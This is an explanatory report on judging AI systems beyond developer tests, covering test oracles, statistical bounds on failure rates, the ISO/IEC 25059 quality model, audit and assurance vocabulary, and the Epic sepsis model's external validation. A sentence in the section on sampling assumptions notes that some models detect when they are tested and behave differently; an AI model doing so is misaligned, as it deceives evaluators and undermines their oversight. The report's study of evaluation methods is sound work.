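# Assessing the Quality of AI Systems Beyond Software Testing, and Who Can Do It

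## What software testing shows, and what it leaves open for AI systems

Software testing means running a program, or reading its code and documents, to find out whether it has the properties its makers intended. Developers of AI systems do this too. An AI system consists of a trained model and the software, data, safeguards and people around it in use. Much of it is ordinary software, which ordinary tests suit well. These tests are less suited to the trained model and to the questions that buyers, regulators and affected people ask: how often the system will be wrong in their own setting, whether it treats some people worse than others, and whether it earns back its cost. Hospitals, cities, insurers and standards bodies have tried several kinds of examination that go beyond the developer's tests, which they call audits, assurance or certification, but they have not settled who is fit to carry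 them out.

### An ordinary test

Suppose a library wants a program that calculates late fees. The specification, the written statement of what the program must do, sets the fee at £0 for a book up to 7 days late, £5 for 8 to 60 days, and £20 for more than 60 days. A tester picks an input (ten days late), reads the expected output (£5) from the specification, and runs the program. The test passes if the program returns £5 and fails otherwise.

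The tester can do this because there is a source outside the program for judging its output, called a test oracle. ISO/IEC's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing* (2020), a technical report on AI from two international standards bodies, defines the oracle as a "source of information for determining whether a test has passed or failed". Here the oracle is the specification, but it can also be a similar program or a human expert.

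Testing the program with a book ten days late exercises only one of its three branches. Adding a book three days late and one ninety days late brings the tester to 100% branch coverage. Coverage is the share of some countable set (branches, lines of code, combinations of inputs) that the tests have exercised. Even with full branch coverage, the tests can miss errors. If the programmer typed "fewer than 7" where the specification has "up to 7", the program would pass all three tests but overcharge everyone who is exactly a week late. An experienced tester therefore also tries 7, 8, 60 and 61 days, because such mistakes tend to occur at the boundaries between branches. If the results for 8 and 60 are both correct, there is good reason to trust the result for 33, because the same line of code handles all three.

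### What changes with a trained model

The last step, from tested cases to similar ones, fails for a trained model. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023), in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, contrast two ways of making software. In the older way, a person writes the function with a formal goal in mind. In the data-driven way, an optimisation procedure adjusts millions or billions of parameters until the function fits a set of examples, and the procedure's technical target often differs from what users care about. Nobody can predict the result analytically, and the model may fail on an input that lies between three or four others it handles properly.

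The specification thins out as well. "Recognise pneumonia on a chest X-ray" is a wish, and if anyone could spell it out as rules there would be little need to train a model. Without a specification the tester often has no oracle, and ISO/IEC's 2020 report treats this "test oracle problem" as the main challenge in testing AI. It also describes ways round it. Testers can build or borrow an independent variant of the system, a pseudo-oracle, and look for cases where the two disagree. Or they can use metamorphic testing, which does without the right answer and relies on knowing how the answer should move when the input moves. If a loan applicant's income rises and nothing else changes, an approval should not turn into a refusal. A violation exposes a fault. The absence of violations is weaker evidence, since a model can be consistently wrong. (Developers of text-producing systems also use a second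 model as judge, and then somebody has to check the judge.)

Outputs can also differ from run to run. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can pass a test once and fail it the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this for refusals of harmful requests. It ran Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, in 20 configurations per prompt, varying the random seed and the "temperature", which controls how random the choice of words is. A larger Llama model labelled the responses, and the majority label counted as the truth. A single run agreed with that majority 92.5% of the time, so about one prompt in thirteen would have received the wrong verdict. Three runs raised agreement to 95%. The exact figures are specific to one small model and one judge, but repeating a test takes so little effort that running it only once is hard to justify.

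Coverage is much less meaningful for neural networks. Engineers have proposed neuron coverage, the proportion of a network's artificial neurons that a set of tests activates. It is easy to count, but a high figure is poor evidence that the outputs are right, because a neuron doesn't correspond to a written requirement the way a branch in the library program corresponds to a line of the specification.

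Two further differences concern data. Mislabelled training examples can cause a fault even when every line of code is correct. Performance can also decay after release, because the world that supplies the system's inputs has changed, whereas the library's program will still charge the same £5 in ten years. This decay without any change to the system is known in the standards as concept drift.

### How much a clean run proves

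If nobody can reason from one case to the next, sampling has to do the work. Testers draw cases at random from the setting in which people will use the system, and count. Suppose n cases all come out right, and let p be the true failure rate. Each case passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent cases all pass with probability (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that still leaves such a clean run a 5% chance satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

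p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for larger n the bound is roughly 3/n. Medicine has used this shortcut for decades. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) credited the formula to Hanley and recommended it, for n above 30, to surgeons who had begun reporting complication rates of zero.

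| Clean cases (n) | 95% upper bound | 3/n |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | no use |
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 299 | 0.997% | 1.003% |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% |

One pass is therefore compatible with a system that fails nineteen times in twenty. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs 299 cases with no failures, or 473 with only one. The 95% describes the test procedure, meaning that a system with a true failure rate of 1% or more would pass all 299 cases at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this system has a 95% chance of having a failure rate below 1%. That chance also depends on how plausible a low rate was before testing.

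In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) applies this to tests that try to provoke harmful output. AdvBench, a set of 520 prompts, is large enough to support a claim at the 1% level, and Kaur argues against dismissing such benchmarks. They provide much weaker evidence about rarer harms, such as whether a model produces a harmful answer once in 1,000 prompts or once in 2,000. If none of the 520 prompts produces a harmful answer, the odds of the higher rate are multiplied by 0.77, a small change. Even 100,000 independent prompts with no harmful answers cannot halve the odds of a given rate relative to half that rate if the given rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For harms rarer than that, Kaur recommends seeking other kinds of evidence instead of larger benchmarks.

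### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the test cases are representative and independent, and that the system in use is the one that was tested. In practice, all three assumptions often fail.

Test cases can be representative only if somebody defines what they represent. Nessler and colleagues ask for a description of the intended use that is exact enough for an outsider to follow it and collect random cases one at a time. For a medical system, this includes the specification of the X-ray machine and the positioning of patients. Nessler and colleagues also call it a fallacy to use fixed test sets for certification. Once a set matters commercially, information about it gets into training, and a good score may then reflect earlier exposure to the set. Random sampling does not help against users who deliberately look for failures, because their inputs do not come from the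 ordinary distribution. Some models can also detect a test and behave differently during it.

A sample can represent the whole population and still include few cases from some groups. If a group makes up a tenth of the population, a representative sample of 299 cases with no failures includes about 30 from that group, so the upper bound on the failure rate for its members is 9.5%.

Dependence between cases is easier to overlook. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a benchmark on industrial maintenance, derives about 45 questions from each underlying rule. A model that gets one of them right tends to get the others right, so the extra questions add very little information. After correction for this, the benchmark is equivalent to only 127 to 133 independent questions, about a fortieth of its actual size. The margin of error on a score of 75% widens from 1.2 points to 7.5, and the apparent differences between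 three leading models are no longer reliable. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the general correction, a standard error that grows with the correlation within each cluster of related questions, and warns that published intervals for some reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow. As a rough illustration, the same fortyfold reduction would make the 299 clean results in the case above equivalent to seven or eight independent ones, and the bound on the failure rate would rise from 1% to about a third.

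The last assumption is no longer true once somebody changes the system. A retrained model is a different function, and Nessler and colleagues hold that only a new statistically valid test can measure the effect of a change. They concede that a procedure might tolerate a few small, controlled updates between full tests. But they do not say how small the updates must be, which is the practical question for products that a supplier updates every few weeks.

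### What carries over from conventional testing

Most software testing methods still work for AI systems. The current reference is ISO/IEC's technical specification TS 42119-2, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI* (2025), which applies the existing international software testing standards to AI systems. It takes a risk-based approach, in which the team lists what could go wrong, estimates how likely and how severe each event would be, and chooses tests accordingly. Checklists of quality characteristics, such as robustness and transparency, help the team list the risks.

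The ISO/IEC specification keeps the usual stages of software testing: unit tests on small pieces of code, integration tests on pieces working together, system tests on the whole, and acceptance tests with users in mind. It adds two stages between unit and integration testing. Data quality testing examines the data that will produce the model, and model testing checks whether the model performs acceptably in its intended context. Ordinary functional, accessibility, compatibility and disaster-recovery tests still apply, as do techniques such as choosing boundary values and reviews in which people read a dataset or a design without running anything. To monitor for drift in production, ISO/IEC prescribes repeating the original model tests at intervals.

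According to the same document, testing cannot treat every risk, so an organisation may have to accept a risk, transfer it or prepare a contingency plan. A risk-based method also depends on its initial list of risks. If that list omits the risk that the system will refuse one group of people too often, nobody will design a test to catch it.

In practice, the later stages get the least attention. *An AI System Evaluation Framework for Advancing AI Safety* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) points out that an object-recognition model that works well for parking is not enough to make a car safe, because the car must also steer precisely and avoid obstacles. Yet *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI target the model and 3% target the full system.

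### One loan model, judged three ways

Even if a system passes every test in that list, it may still be unclear whether the system is any good. That depends on whether it works reliably (a technical question), treats people acceptably (an ethical one), and provides enough value to justify its cost and liability (a commercial one).

A hypothetical bank buys a model to approve or refuse loans and tests it on 1,000 applicants. Of these, 900 belong to a majority group, and 800 of them would repay. The other 100 belong to a minority group, and 80 of them would repay. In the majority group, the model refuses 30 applicants who would repay and approves 20 who would default. In the minority group, it refuses 30 who would repay and approves none who would default. The model makes 80 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, so its accuracy is 92%, which looks good in the technical report.

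Among applicants who would have repaid, the model refuses 3.75% of those in the majority group and 37.5% of those in the minority group, ten times the rate. The overall score barely reflects this ethical problem because so few of the cases come from the minority group. Equal refusal rates would not be enough to make a model good, because a model that tossed a coin would refuse good applicants from both groups at the same rate and be useless.

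Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank £500 and a default costs it £10,000. The 820 good loans bring in £410,000 and the 20 defaults lose £200,000, so the bank makes £210,000. That is £30,000 more than its old procedure made on the same applicants. If the licence, the monitoring and the staff who handle complaints cost £60,000, the bank is £30,000 worse off with the new model, even though the model is accurate and before counting any discrimination claims.

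The invented bank knows how every applicant would have behaved. A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it has no oracle for the applicants whom an unfair model would wrong.

The dimensions are also hard to separate in a dispute. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) describes one between Upstart, an American lending company, and the monitor reviewing its compliance with fair-lending principles. They were trying to establish whether there was a workable alternative model that was as accurate as the baseline and had less disparate impact, meaning less unequal effect on a protected group. They reached an impasse over method because they disagreed about how to allow for statistical uncertainty. The answer to the seemingly technical question of whether two models were "equally accurate" determined whether the lender had a fairer option.

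### Names for the judgment, and for the people who make it

Assessment is the general word for any structured judgment of an AI system or its developer. Bogen complains that people use more specific terms, such as auditing, impact assessment, red-teaming, evaluation and assurance, interchangeably, and that the words risk losing their meaning. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment — Vocabulary and general principles* (2020) defines several of them. Its umbrella term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that an object meets specified requirements, which may come from a law, a standard or a contract.

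Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure and gives a result such as "right in 92% of cases". An audit compares evidence with requirements set beforehand and produces findings. If a rule capped the gap in refusal rates between groups, an auditor could find that the bank's model breaks it. Davis and colleagues take three traditional conditions for an audit from aerospace: independent external auditors, a traceable process under a standard, and evidence from the level at which the fault would occur. Under the third condition, a fault of the whole system calls for a test of the whole system. Work called AI auditing often lacks the independence, and much of it has not yet been put into practice. Of the 58 documents that Davis and colleagues reviewed, 65.5% propose or conceptualise an approach instead of applying an existing one.

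Assurance examines both results and the process behind them, so that others have good grounds for confidence. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) takes the distinction between audit and assurance from business accounting, where an audit checks a company's statements and records, and assurance also examines how the company produces them. At the bank, assurance would mean asking who chose the training data, who hears appeals and who would notice drift. The paper also describes audits as backward-looking and punitive, and assurance as constructive. That contrast is a choice of emphasis, as the paper more or less acknowledges, and an audit in ISO/IEC's vocabulary can cover processes as well as products.

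Certification is a written statement by an outside body that a product, organisation or person meets a standard. The body that writes the standard does not have to issue the certificate, and ISO's *Conformity assessment* page tells companies to go to an external certifier. A certificate does not by itself carry a legal guarantee.

The "party" labels describe the assessor's relationship to the product and its provider. A first party assesses its own product, as when a developer tests its own model. ISO/IEC applies this label even to an outside consultant who works under the developer's control. A second party, such as a bank that buys the model, has a user's interest in the product. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

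Writers on AI change what these labels mean. For Kim and colleagues, a third party is anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system, which on its face could include another department of the same company. Bogen, drawing on earlier work by Raji and colleagues, counts reviewers under contract to the assessed company as second parties, which would exclude most paid auditors from the third-party class. A reader therefore learns little from the words "third-party audit" without also knowing who chose the systems and the questions, who decided what to publish, and whether the assessor hopes for more work from the same client.

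An assessor needs the expertise to find a fault as well as the independence to look for it and report it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls for both, including deep expertise in evaluation, safety, security and governance. An expert who needs the client's next contract may leave the 37.5% out of the report. An independent assessor without that expertise may never think to split the refusals by group.

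Accreditation is formal recognition by another body that a certifier, laboratory or auditor is competent and impartial and works consistently. It applies only to the assessor, so a loan model can be certified but not accredited in this sense.

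## The ISO quality model for AI systems

A quality model is a shared list of properties for developers, buyers and assessors to consider when they judge a system. For software, such models come from SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), a widely used family of standards numbered from ISO/IEC 25000. These models describe the system, whereas a management-system standard such as ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation runs its AI work.

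*Adapting SQuaRE for Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kuwajima and Ishikawa, 2019) describes the SQuaRE family as a tree. A quality model, such as product quality, divides into characteristics, such as reliability, which divide into sub-characteristics, such as maturity. Each sub-characteristic has measures, which are formulas that produce a number. One measure of maturity is mean time between failures. A system that runs for 1,000 hours and fails four times scores 250 hours.

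The general standard in the family is ISO/IEC 25010. The AI standard builds on its 2011 edition, which contains two models. The product quality model covers the system itself: functional suitability, performance efficiency, compatibility, usability, reliability, security, maintainability and portability. The quality in use model covers how well the system serves people in its real setting: effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk, and context coverage, which is whether the other four hold in every setting the system is meant for. The invented bank would assess its loan model's response time under product quality and the money it loses on defaults under quality in use.

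### What the AI standard added

ISO and its partner IEC published ISO/IEC 25059, *Quality model for AI systems*, in June 2023 (ISO, 2023). According to its introduction, AI systems need a separate model because they can replace human decisions, work from noisy or incomplete data, give probabilistic results and adapt while in operation. The standard keeps the general model, adds sub-characteristics to it and changes the meaning of an existing one.

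| Sub-characteristic | Place in the model | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| User controllability | Product: usability | How far a user can step in appropriately and in time |
| Functional adaptability | Product: functional suitability | How accurately the system draws information from data or its own earlier actions and uses it in later predictions |
| Robustness | Product: reliability | How far the system keeps its level of correctness under any circumstances |
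| Transparency | Product: usability; in use: satisfaction | How far appropriate information about the system reaches the people concerned |
| Intervenability | Product: security | How far an operator can step in soon enough to prevent harm |
| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | In use: freedom from risk | How far the system reduces potential risks to society |
| Functional correctness (changed) | Product: functional suitability | How far results are correct and precise enough, given that some errors are normal |

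User controllability and intervenability are easy to confuse. For intervenability, the draft of the first edition (ISO, 2022) requires that an operator be able to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. At the bank, a loan officer who can correct a single decision has user controllability, while intervenability would be the power to halt all automatic refusals once something has gone wrong.

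Unusually for a quality characteristic, more functional adaptability can make a system worse. ISO warns in the same draft that a system that learns from its own past choices can reinforce a human bias. This could happen at a bank that retrains its model only on the loans the model approved. A system can also count as adaptable without learning continuously, by switching between ready-made models when its environment changes.

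The model has no separate entry for fairness, which appears in a note to societal and ethical risk mitigation alongside accountability, privacy, human control of technology, the rule of law, labour practices and several other concerns. In 2019, Kuwajima and Ishikawa had proposed separate entries for fairness and for risks to human autonomy, based on the European Commission's ethics guidelines. An assessor who works through the published list will reach the gap in the bank's refusal rates only if they take the broad entry on societal and ethical risk mitigation seriously.

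### Why correctness needed a new meaning

The general model defines functional correctness as the degree to which a system gives correct results with the precision needed, usually measured as the share of functions that do so. This suits the library's late-fee program, which has three functions (no fee, £5 and £20) and scores two thirds if one of them is wrong. The loan model has a single function, which is right 92% of the time. By this measure, any mistake makes that function incorrect, so every trained model would fail. ISO therefore amended the description in the 2022 draft to say that a certain error rate is expected, and that evaluators need to measure both correct and incorrect results carefully.

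Kuwajima and Ishikawa had attributed the problem to counting functions. Training produces one large, fuzzy function, such as "detect any pedestrian", whose parts nobody has specified. They propose dividing the test data into smaller functions with the help of people who know the application. For pedestrian detection, each smaller function could cover one type of pedestrian in one kind of weather. Evaluators then measure each function separately and attach an uncertainty to each result, because a model can sometimes succeed and sometimes fail on the same small function.

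### From a list to an evaluation

ISO followed up in January 2024 with a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 25058, which gives guidance on applying the model, one sub-characteristic at a time (ISO, 2024). For many of the sub-characteristics that come from ordinary software, the specification refers the evaluator to measures in an older standard, ISO/IEC 25023. For the AI-specific ones, it lists things for the evaluator to do.

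To evaluate correctness, a team chooses measures that suit the task and the stakeholders' aims. It keeps training, validation and test data separate, checks results for known groups of people to detect bias, and continues measuring after release. Depending on the system, it can add metamorphic tests, a panel of experts, a comparison with the method being replaced, or a field trial.

No test could confirm robustness "under any circumstances", so the specification starts from a bounded domain, a clear description of normal operating conditions. The team tests across that domain, then tries rare events and attacks to find the point at which the system breaks. The system also needs a fallback, such as a queue for human decisions when its confidence is too low. For user controllability, the team tests each control function for correctness, speed, the number of operations it takes, and reliability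 under deliberately introduced faults. For transparency, which depends less on testing, the specification calls for named owners who answer for the system and plain information about its limits and risks.

Under freedom from risk, TS 25058 has separate clauses on economic risk, health and safety, the environment, and society and ethics. Past failures collected in *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a review in the journal *Electronics*, show what belongs under these headings:

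- Economic: the property company Zillow used a model that overestimated house prices in a volatile market. It lost about $500 million, laid off around 2,000 people and closed the business.
- Health and safety: an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018. The system had misclassified her, but the emergency brakes were also disabled and the driver was looking at a phone.
- Societal and ethical: Britain's exam-grading algorithm of 2020 lowered about 40% of grades compared with teachers' assessments and made inequality worse.

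The review includes no environmental case. Under that heading, the draft second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 mentions pollution, waste and resource depletion. A test-set score would not have revealed the disabled brakes or the size of Zillow's bets, so evaluating these risks requires examining the organisation and its setting as well as the model.

### One requirement followed to its verdict

*AI Evaluation and ISO Standards* (Trenta, 2024) sets out the steps from ISO/IEC 25040, the family's standard on evaluation. The evaluator measures, rates each result on its own scale, and then rates several results together. The outcome is a pass or fail result, which is enough for certification, or a quality score, which Trenta thinks is more useful to industry and users.

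At the bank, these steps could apply to functional correctness as follows. The system is required to decide more than 90% of applications correctly. The measure is the share of decisions that are correct. On the 1,000 test applicants, 920 decisions are correct, or 92%, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. This exceeds the threshold, so the system meets the requirement.

The *Electronics* review describes how evaluators can turn such passes into a score. They calculate the proportion of requirements fulfilled, counting a requirement as fulfilled only if its share of successful runs exceeds the threshold. The bank has one requirement and its model fulfils it, so the model scores 100% for correctness despite making 80 mistakes, but it would score zero at 89% accuracy.

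The verdict also changes if the bank follows Kuwajima and Ishikawa and sets the same requirement for each group. The model is right in 850 of 900 cases (94.4%) in the majority group, which passes, and in 70 of 100 in the minority group, which fails. The correctness score drops from 100% to 50%, even though the model, data and threshold are the same. Writing the requirements therefore influences the verdict as much as running the tests does.

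### An electricity predictor that scored three out of five

*Towards Quality Assessment of AI Systems* (Oviedo Lama, Guerrero Sosa and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of evaluating a real system in this way. All five researchers work at the University of Castilla-La Mancha in Spain, and two also work at AQCLab, a software-quality laboratory. They wanted to try out the evaluation method and software they had built. Public research funds supported the work.

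The evaluators considered three AI systems. They dropped one that judged people's skills from videos because it needed too much computing power and its results were subjective. Documents for the second, from the car industry, were hard to obtain because of confidentiality. The third predicts how strongly a given day will raise or lower the electricity consumption of a type of customer, such as family homes or street lighting. They chose it because it was the most practical to evaluate, so the exercise was a favourable trial of the method.

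The predictor is a set of 266 fuzzy rules rather than a neural network. These are if-then rules that use graded categories such as "cold" or "mild", and they draw on 14 variables, including season, rainfall and public holidays. The two functional requirements were to predict the size of the effect and its direction, each with an accuracy above 60%. The evaluators had the running system, its rules, its documentation and the developer's test cases, and they planned the work with the development team.

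The evaluators measured only functional suitability, one characteristic of product quality. More than 300 runs of each test case exercised 34.61% of the rules. The developers then looked for new data, and a total of 338 runs per test case raised this to 41.35%, about 110 of the 266 rules. The team had no time for more, so the evaluators scored the system as it stood.

| Sub-characteristic | Score out of 100 | Basis |
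|---|---|---|
| Functional completeness | 50 | Implementation 100, tests 0 |
| Functional correctness | 100 | Both requirements above 60% accuracy |
| Functional appropriateness | 100 | The one specified usage goal met |
| Functional adaptability | 100 | Both requirements counted as improved |

Together these gave a functional suitability of 3 out of 5. The most useful finding was the zero for tests. For spring and autumn, the test data included only mild days, so the system's rules for cold and hot days in those seasons had never been tested. The evaluators gave their report to the company that owned the system, which was interested and promised to improve its testing in future projects. But it left this system's tests unchanged because users were satisfied and it lacked the staff and time.

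The perfect scores deserve less trust. Accuracy was only slightly above 60%, and with 338 independent runs the margin of error at that level is about 5 points, so the true figure could be below the requirement. The case study also gives no baseline, such as how often a simple guess would be right. The score of 100 for adaptability is even stranger, because the rules are fixed and the system does not learn in use. According to the *Electronics* review, the method treats a requirement as improved if its share of correct results exceeds the specified threshold. Correctness is tested the same way, so one result produced both perfect scores.

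Oviedo Lama and colleagues concede that their scoring is too lenient, since a system can reach 3 out of 5 with a zero for one of its properties, and they call for stricter thresholds. They also list difficulties specific to evaluating an AI system. Organisations that build such systems often have no formal requirements or test cases to hand over, and evaluators need to run each test many times, with data varied enough to cover what the model does. The system they evaluated used fixed rules, which made the work easier. The evaluators could count the rules, so they knew how much they had left untested, and one round of tests was enough because fixed rules always give the same output. A neural network has no rules to count. It can give repeatable outputs if its parameters stay fixed, but one that keeps learning in use would need further rounds of tests.

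### The dispute over missing thresholds

ISO/IEC 25059 contains no measures, and ISO states in TS 25058 that the guidance sets no exact measurements or thresholds. Oviedo Lama and colleagues therefore treat the model as a starting point that industry cannot apply until somebody supplies measures and thresholds. Without them, two evaluators can use the same vocabulary and reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

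ISO replies that measurements and thresholds vary with the nature of each system. This is true as far as it goes, since the 60% that satisfied the electricity company would be unsafe in a system that brakes a car. Trenta also distinguishes local from global benchmarking. An organisation can always measure its own product and rate it against its own targets, but comparing different products is much harder, even when they perform the same task, because they differ in models, algorithms and training data.

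One exception among Trenta's own examples is an International Telecommunication Union recommendation on benchmarking AI processors, which sets a target of 74.9% accuracy for a particular network (ResNet-50) on a particular set of images (ImageNet). Evidently, a standards body can publish a number when it defines the task that narrowly, but a buyer with a different model and different images learns little from it.

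Other examples in the same paper strengthen the complaint. Trenta concludes that several existing evaluations already comply with ISO's approach, even if unintentionally. One is Papers with Code, a website that ranked models on standard datasets. Trenta acknowledges that each ranking used a single dataset in a simplified environment and did not combine several characteristics. If that is enough for compliance, a buyer learns very little from a supplier's statement that its evaluation follows the ISO standards.

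Combining characteristics requires weights, which raise the same problem as thresholds. Trenta gives a formula for an overall quality score:

Q = Σᵢ Wᵢ Σⱼ (Mᵢⱼ / Bᵢⱼ)

Here Mᵢⱼ is the j-th measurement for characteristic i, Bᵢⱼ is the best known value of that measurement, and Wᵢ is the weight of the characteristic. Suppose the bank uses one measurement for accuracy and one for fairness. The model's accuracy is 92% and the best known value is 95%, so its accuracy ratio is 0.97. For fairness, the bank compares the approval rates of applicants who would repay. Dividing the minority group's rate of 62.5% by the majority group's 96.25% gives 0.65, where the ideal is 1. With weights of 0.8 for accuracy and 0.2 for fairness, the model scores 0.90. With the weights reversed, it scores 0.71. The sum also lets a good result make up for a very bad one, much as the 3 out of 5 masked the zero for tests.

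ISO's reply justifies omitting a universal pass mark, but not omitting rules on how to set one, such as who decides, how many runs they need, which failures no other score can offset, and whether the threshold must be public. A company that sets its own threshold after seeing its results can always pass. ISO plans to replace TS 25058 with a standard that includes quality measures, and a working group has prepared a draft. This may fill part of the gap, since the measures would make results easier to compare, but someone would still have to decide which results are good enough.

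### Product measures and effects on users

Even good thresholds help only if the measures capture what happens to people. *Quality Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* cites interviews by Habibullah and colleagues in which practitioners mostly defined requirements for the whole system and then measured them on the model. It also cites Talia, a system that predicts how patients will respond to online therapy for depression and anxiety. Specialists at Microsoft used Talia to show that evaluating the model is not enough to judge the system's quality in real life, because a correct prediction helps a patient only if a therapist sees and acts on it.

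Some measures don't reflect the user's experience at all. One older proposal measured self-descriptiveness, a system's ability to make clear to its users what it is doing, by the ratio of comment lines to executable statements in the code. A programmer could double that ratio by adding comments, and users would notice no difference. Transparency has a milder form of this problem, since it appears in both models but the review, following TS 25058, applies the same measures in each. For example, the bank could publish everything about its model and still leave a refused applicant unable to understand the decision.

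The guidance also doesn't specify whose interests count. TS 25058 recommends that developers choose a model's final settings, such as the score above which it approves a loan, together with the business users, who at the bank are the lending staff. The applicants have no part in this step, although wrong refusals harm them.

The review proposes its own measures for the newer sub-characteristics, including accessibility and trustworthiness in use. It offers them as a basis for discussion and leaves trials on real systems to future work, so nobody yet knows whether they reflect what users experience. Outsiders might also find them hard to apply, since the review lists a lack of detailed information about real systems among the likely main obstacles.

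### The second edition

Some of the gaps come from timing. The 2023 AI standard extends the 2011 edition of ISO/IEC 25010, which ISO and IEC also replaced in 2023. The new ISO/IEC 25010 covers only product quality and adds safety as a characteristic, with sub-characteristics such as fail-safe behaviour and hazard warning. Quality in use moved to a separate standard, ISO/IEC 25019, which adds acceptability, including whether people have good reason to trust a system. The standards that supply the measures still date from 2016.

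An unpublished second edition of ISO/IEC 25059 is meant to align the AI model with both new standards. The vote on the draft, which was also the European enquiry, ran from 18 December 2025 to 12 March 2026, according to CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 25059* (2025), the European standards committee's version of the text. ISO's page lists no step after the close of that vote, but arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, on a reference site for software architects, already calls the text a final draft. CEN gives 18 July 2027 as the publication date. Until then, the 2023 edition remains current. CEN adopted that edition unchanged as a European standard in August 2024, though whether it is useful as evidence of compliance with EU law is a separate question.

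The draft also adds a model for AI services, meaning the support that users and organisations receive for their AI systems. It covers traceability between outcomes and users' needs, adaptability of the service, and customisation at users' request. The other main addition is environmental sustainability, which is listed under performance efficiency with response time and use of resources. This property will be hard to apply as it stands, because no evaluator can measure it in a single product. The draft defines most properties as the degree to which a system does something, but it defines environmental sustainability as a state in which the ecosystem and its functions survive for present and future generations.

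## Hospital AI: a sepsis alarm and Stanford's review of ethics, usefulness and cost

A hospital that buys an AI system has to decide whether the supplier's test results will hold for its own patients. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm before anyone outside the company that made it had adequately tested it. Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system, reviews each proposed AI system before using it. The review covers ethics, staffing and finances as well as accuracy.

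Sepsis is a runaway response to infection that damages the organs. About one in three patients who die in an American hospital have it, according to *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the University of Michigan's health policy institute, IHPI. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites a 4% increase in mortality for each hour's delay in treatment. Doctors can often be certain about sepsis only in hindsight, so an early warning would be valuable. Hospitals also have reason to want one because federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates.

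Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software runs in more than half of American hospitals, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. The model is a regression formula that weighs items in a patient's record and produces a risk score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. Epic had developed and validated it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

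### What the alarm caught and missed

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model retrospectively on patients of the university's own hospitals. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) covers 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. With the alert threshold set at a score of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays and missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases. By subtraction, it flagged 843 stays with sepsis and 6,128 without.

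| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sensitivity is the share of sepsis cases that set off the alarm, which was 843 of 2,552, or 33%. Specificity is the share of stays without sepsis in which the alarm did not go off, which was 29,775 of 35,903, or 83%. Both are calculated from the patient's true condition, which a nurse looking at an alert doesn't know. The nurse needs the positive predictive value, the share of alerts that are right. It was 843 of 6,971, or 12%, so staff would have to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

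The negative predictive value, the share of stays without an alarm that were free of sepsis, was much better, at 95%. Staff still learned very little from the absence of an alarm, because 93% of all stays were free of sepsis anyway. Accuracy is even less helpful as a measure. The model was right for 80% of stays, but an alarm that never went off would have been right for 93%.

All these figures depend on the chosen threshold. A lower one would catch more sepsis but produce more false alarms. To compare models without fixing a threshold, researchers use a discrimination score called the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen stay with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen stay without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the Michigan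 researchers found 0.63.

The researchers also examined what the alarm added to ordinary care. Of the 843 sepsis cases it caught, only 183 were patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 hospital stays with an alert. This is an upper limit on the benefit, because the study could not show that an alert would have changed the treatment.

### Two definitions of sepsis

Most of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's comes from their different definitions of sepsis, which served as the test oracle. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told University of Michigan IHPI that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing habits vary between hospitals and departments. Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. A model trained on such data predicts what clinicians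 have already recognised, so it can score well without giving them new information. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and excluded scores from after a clinician had intervened.

Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports that Epic disputed the study. Singh himself said that Epic's analysis was not wrong and that the two sides differed over the definition and timing of sepsis. That seems a fair explanation of why their figures differed, but a hospital buys an alarm to detect sepsis before its staff do, and Epic's definition gave no way to measure whether the alarm did so.

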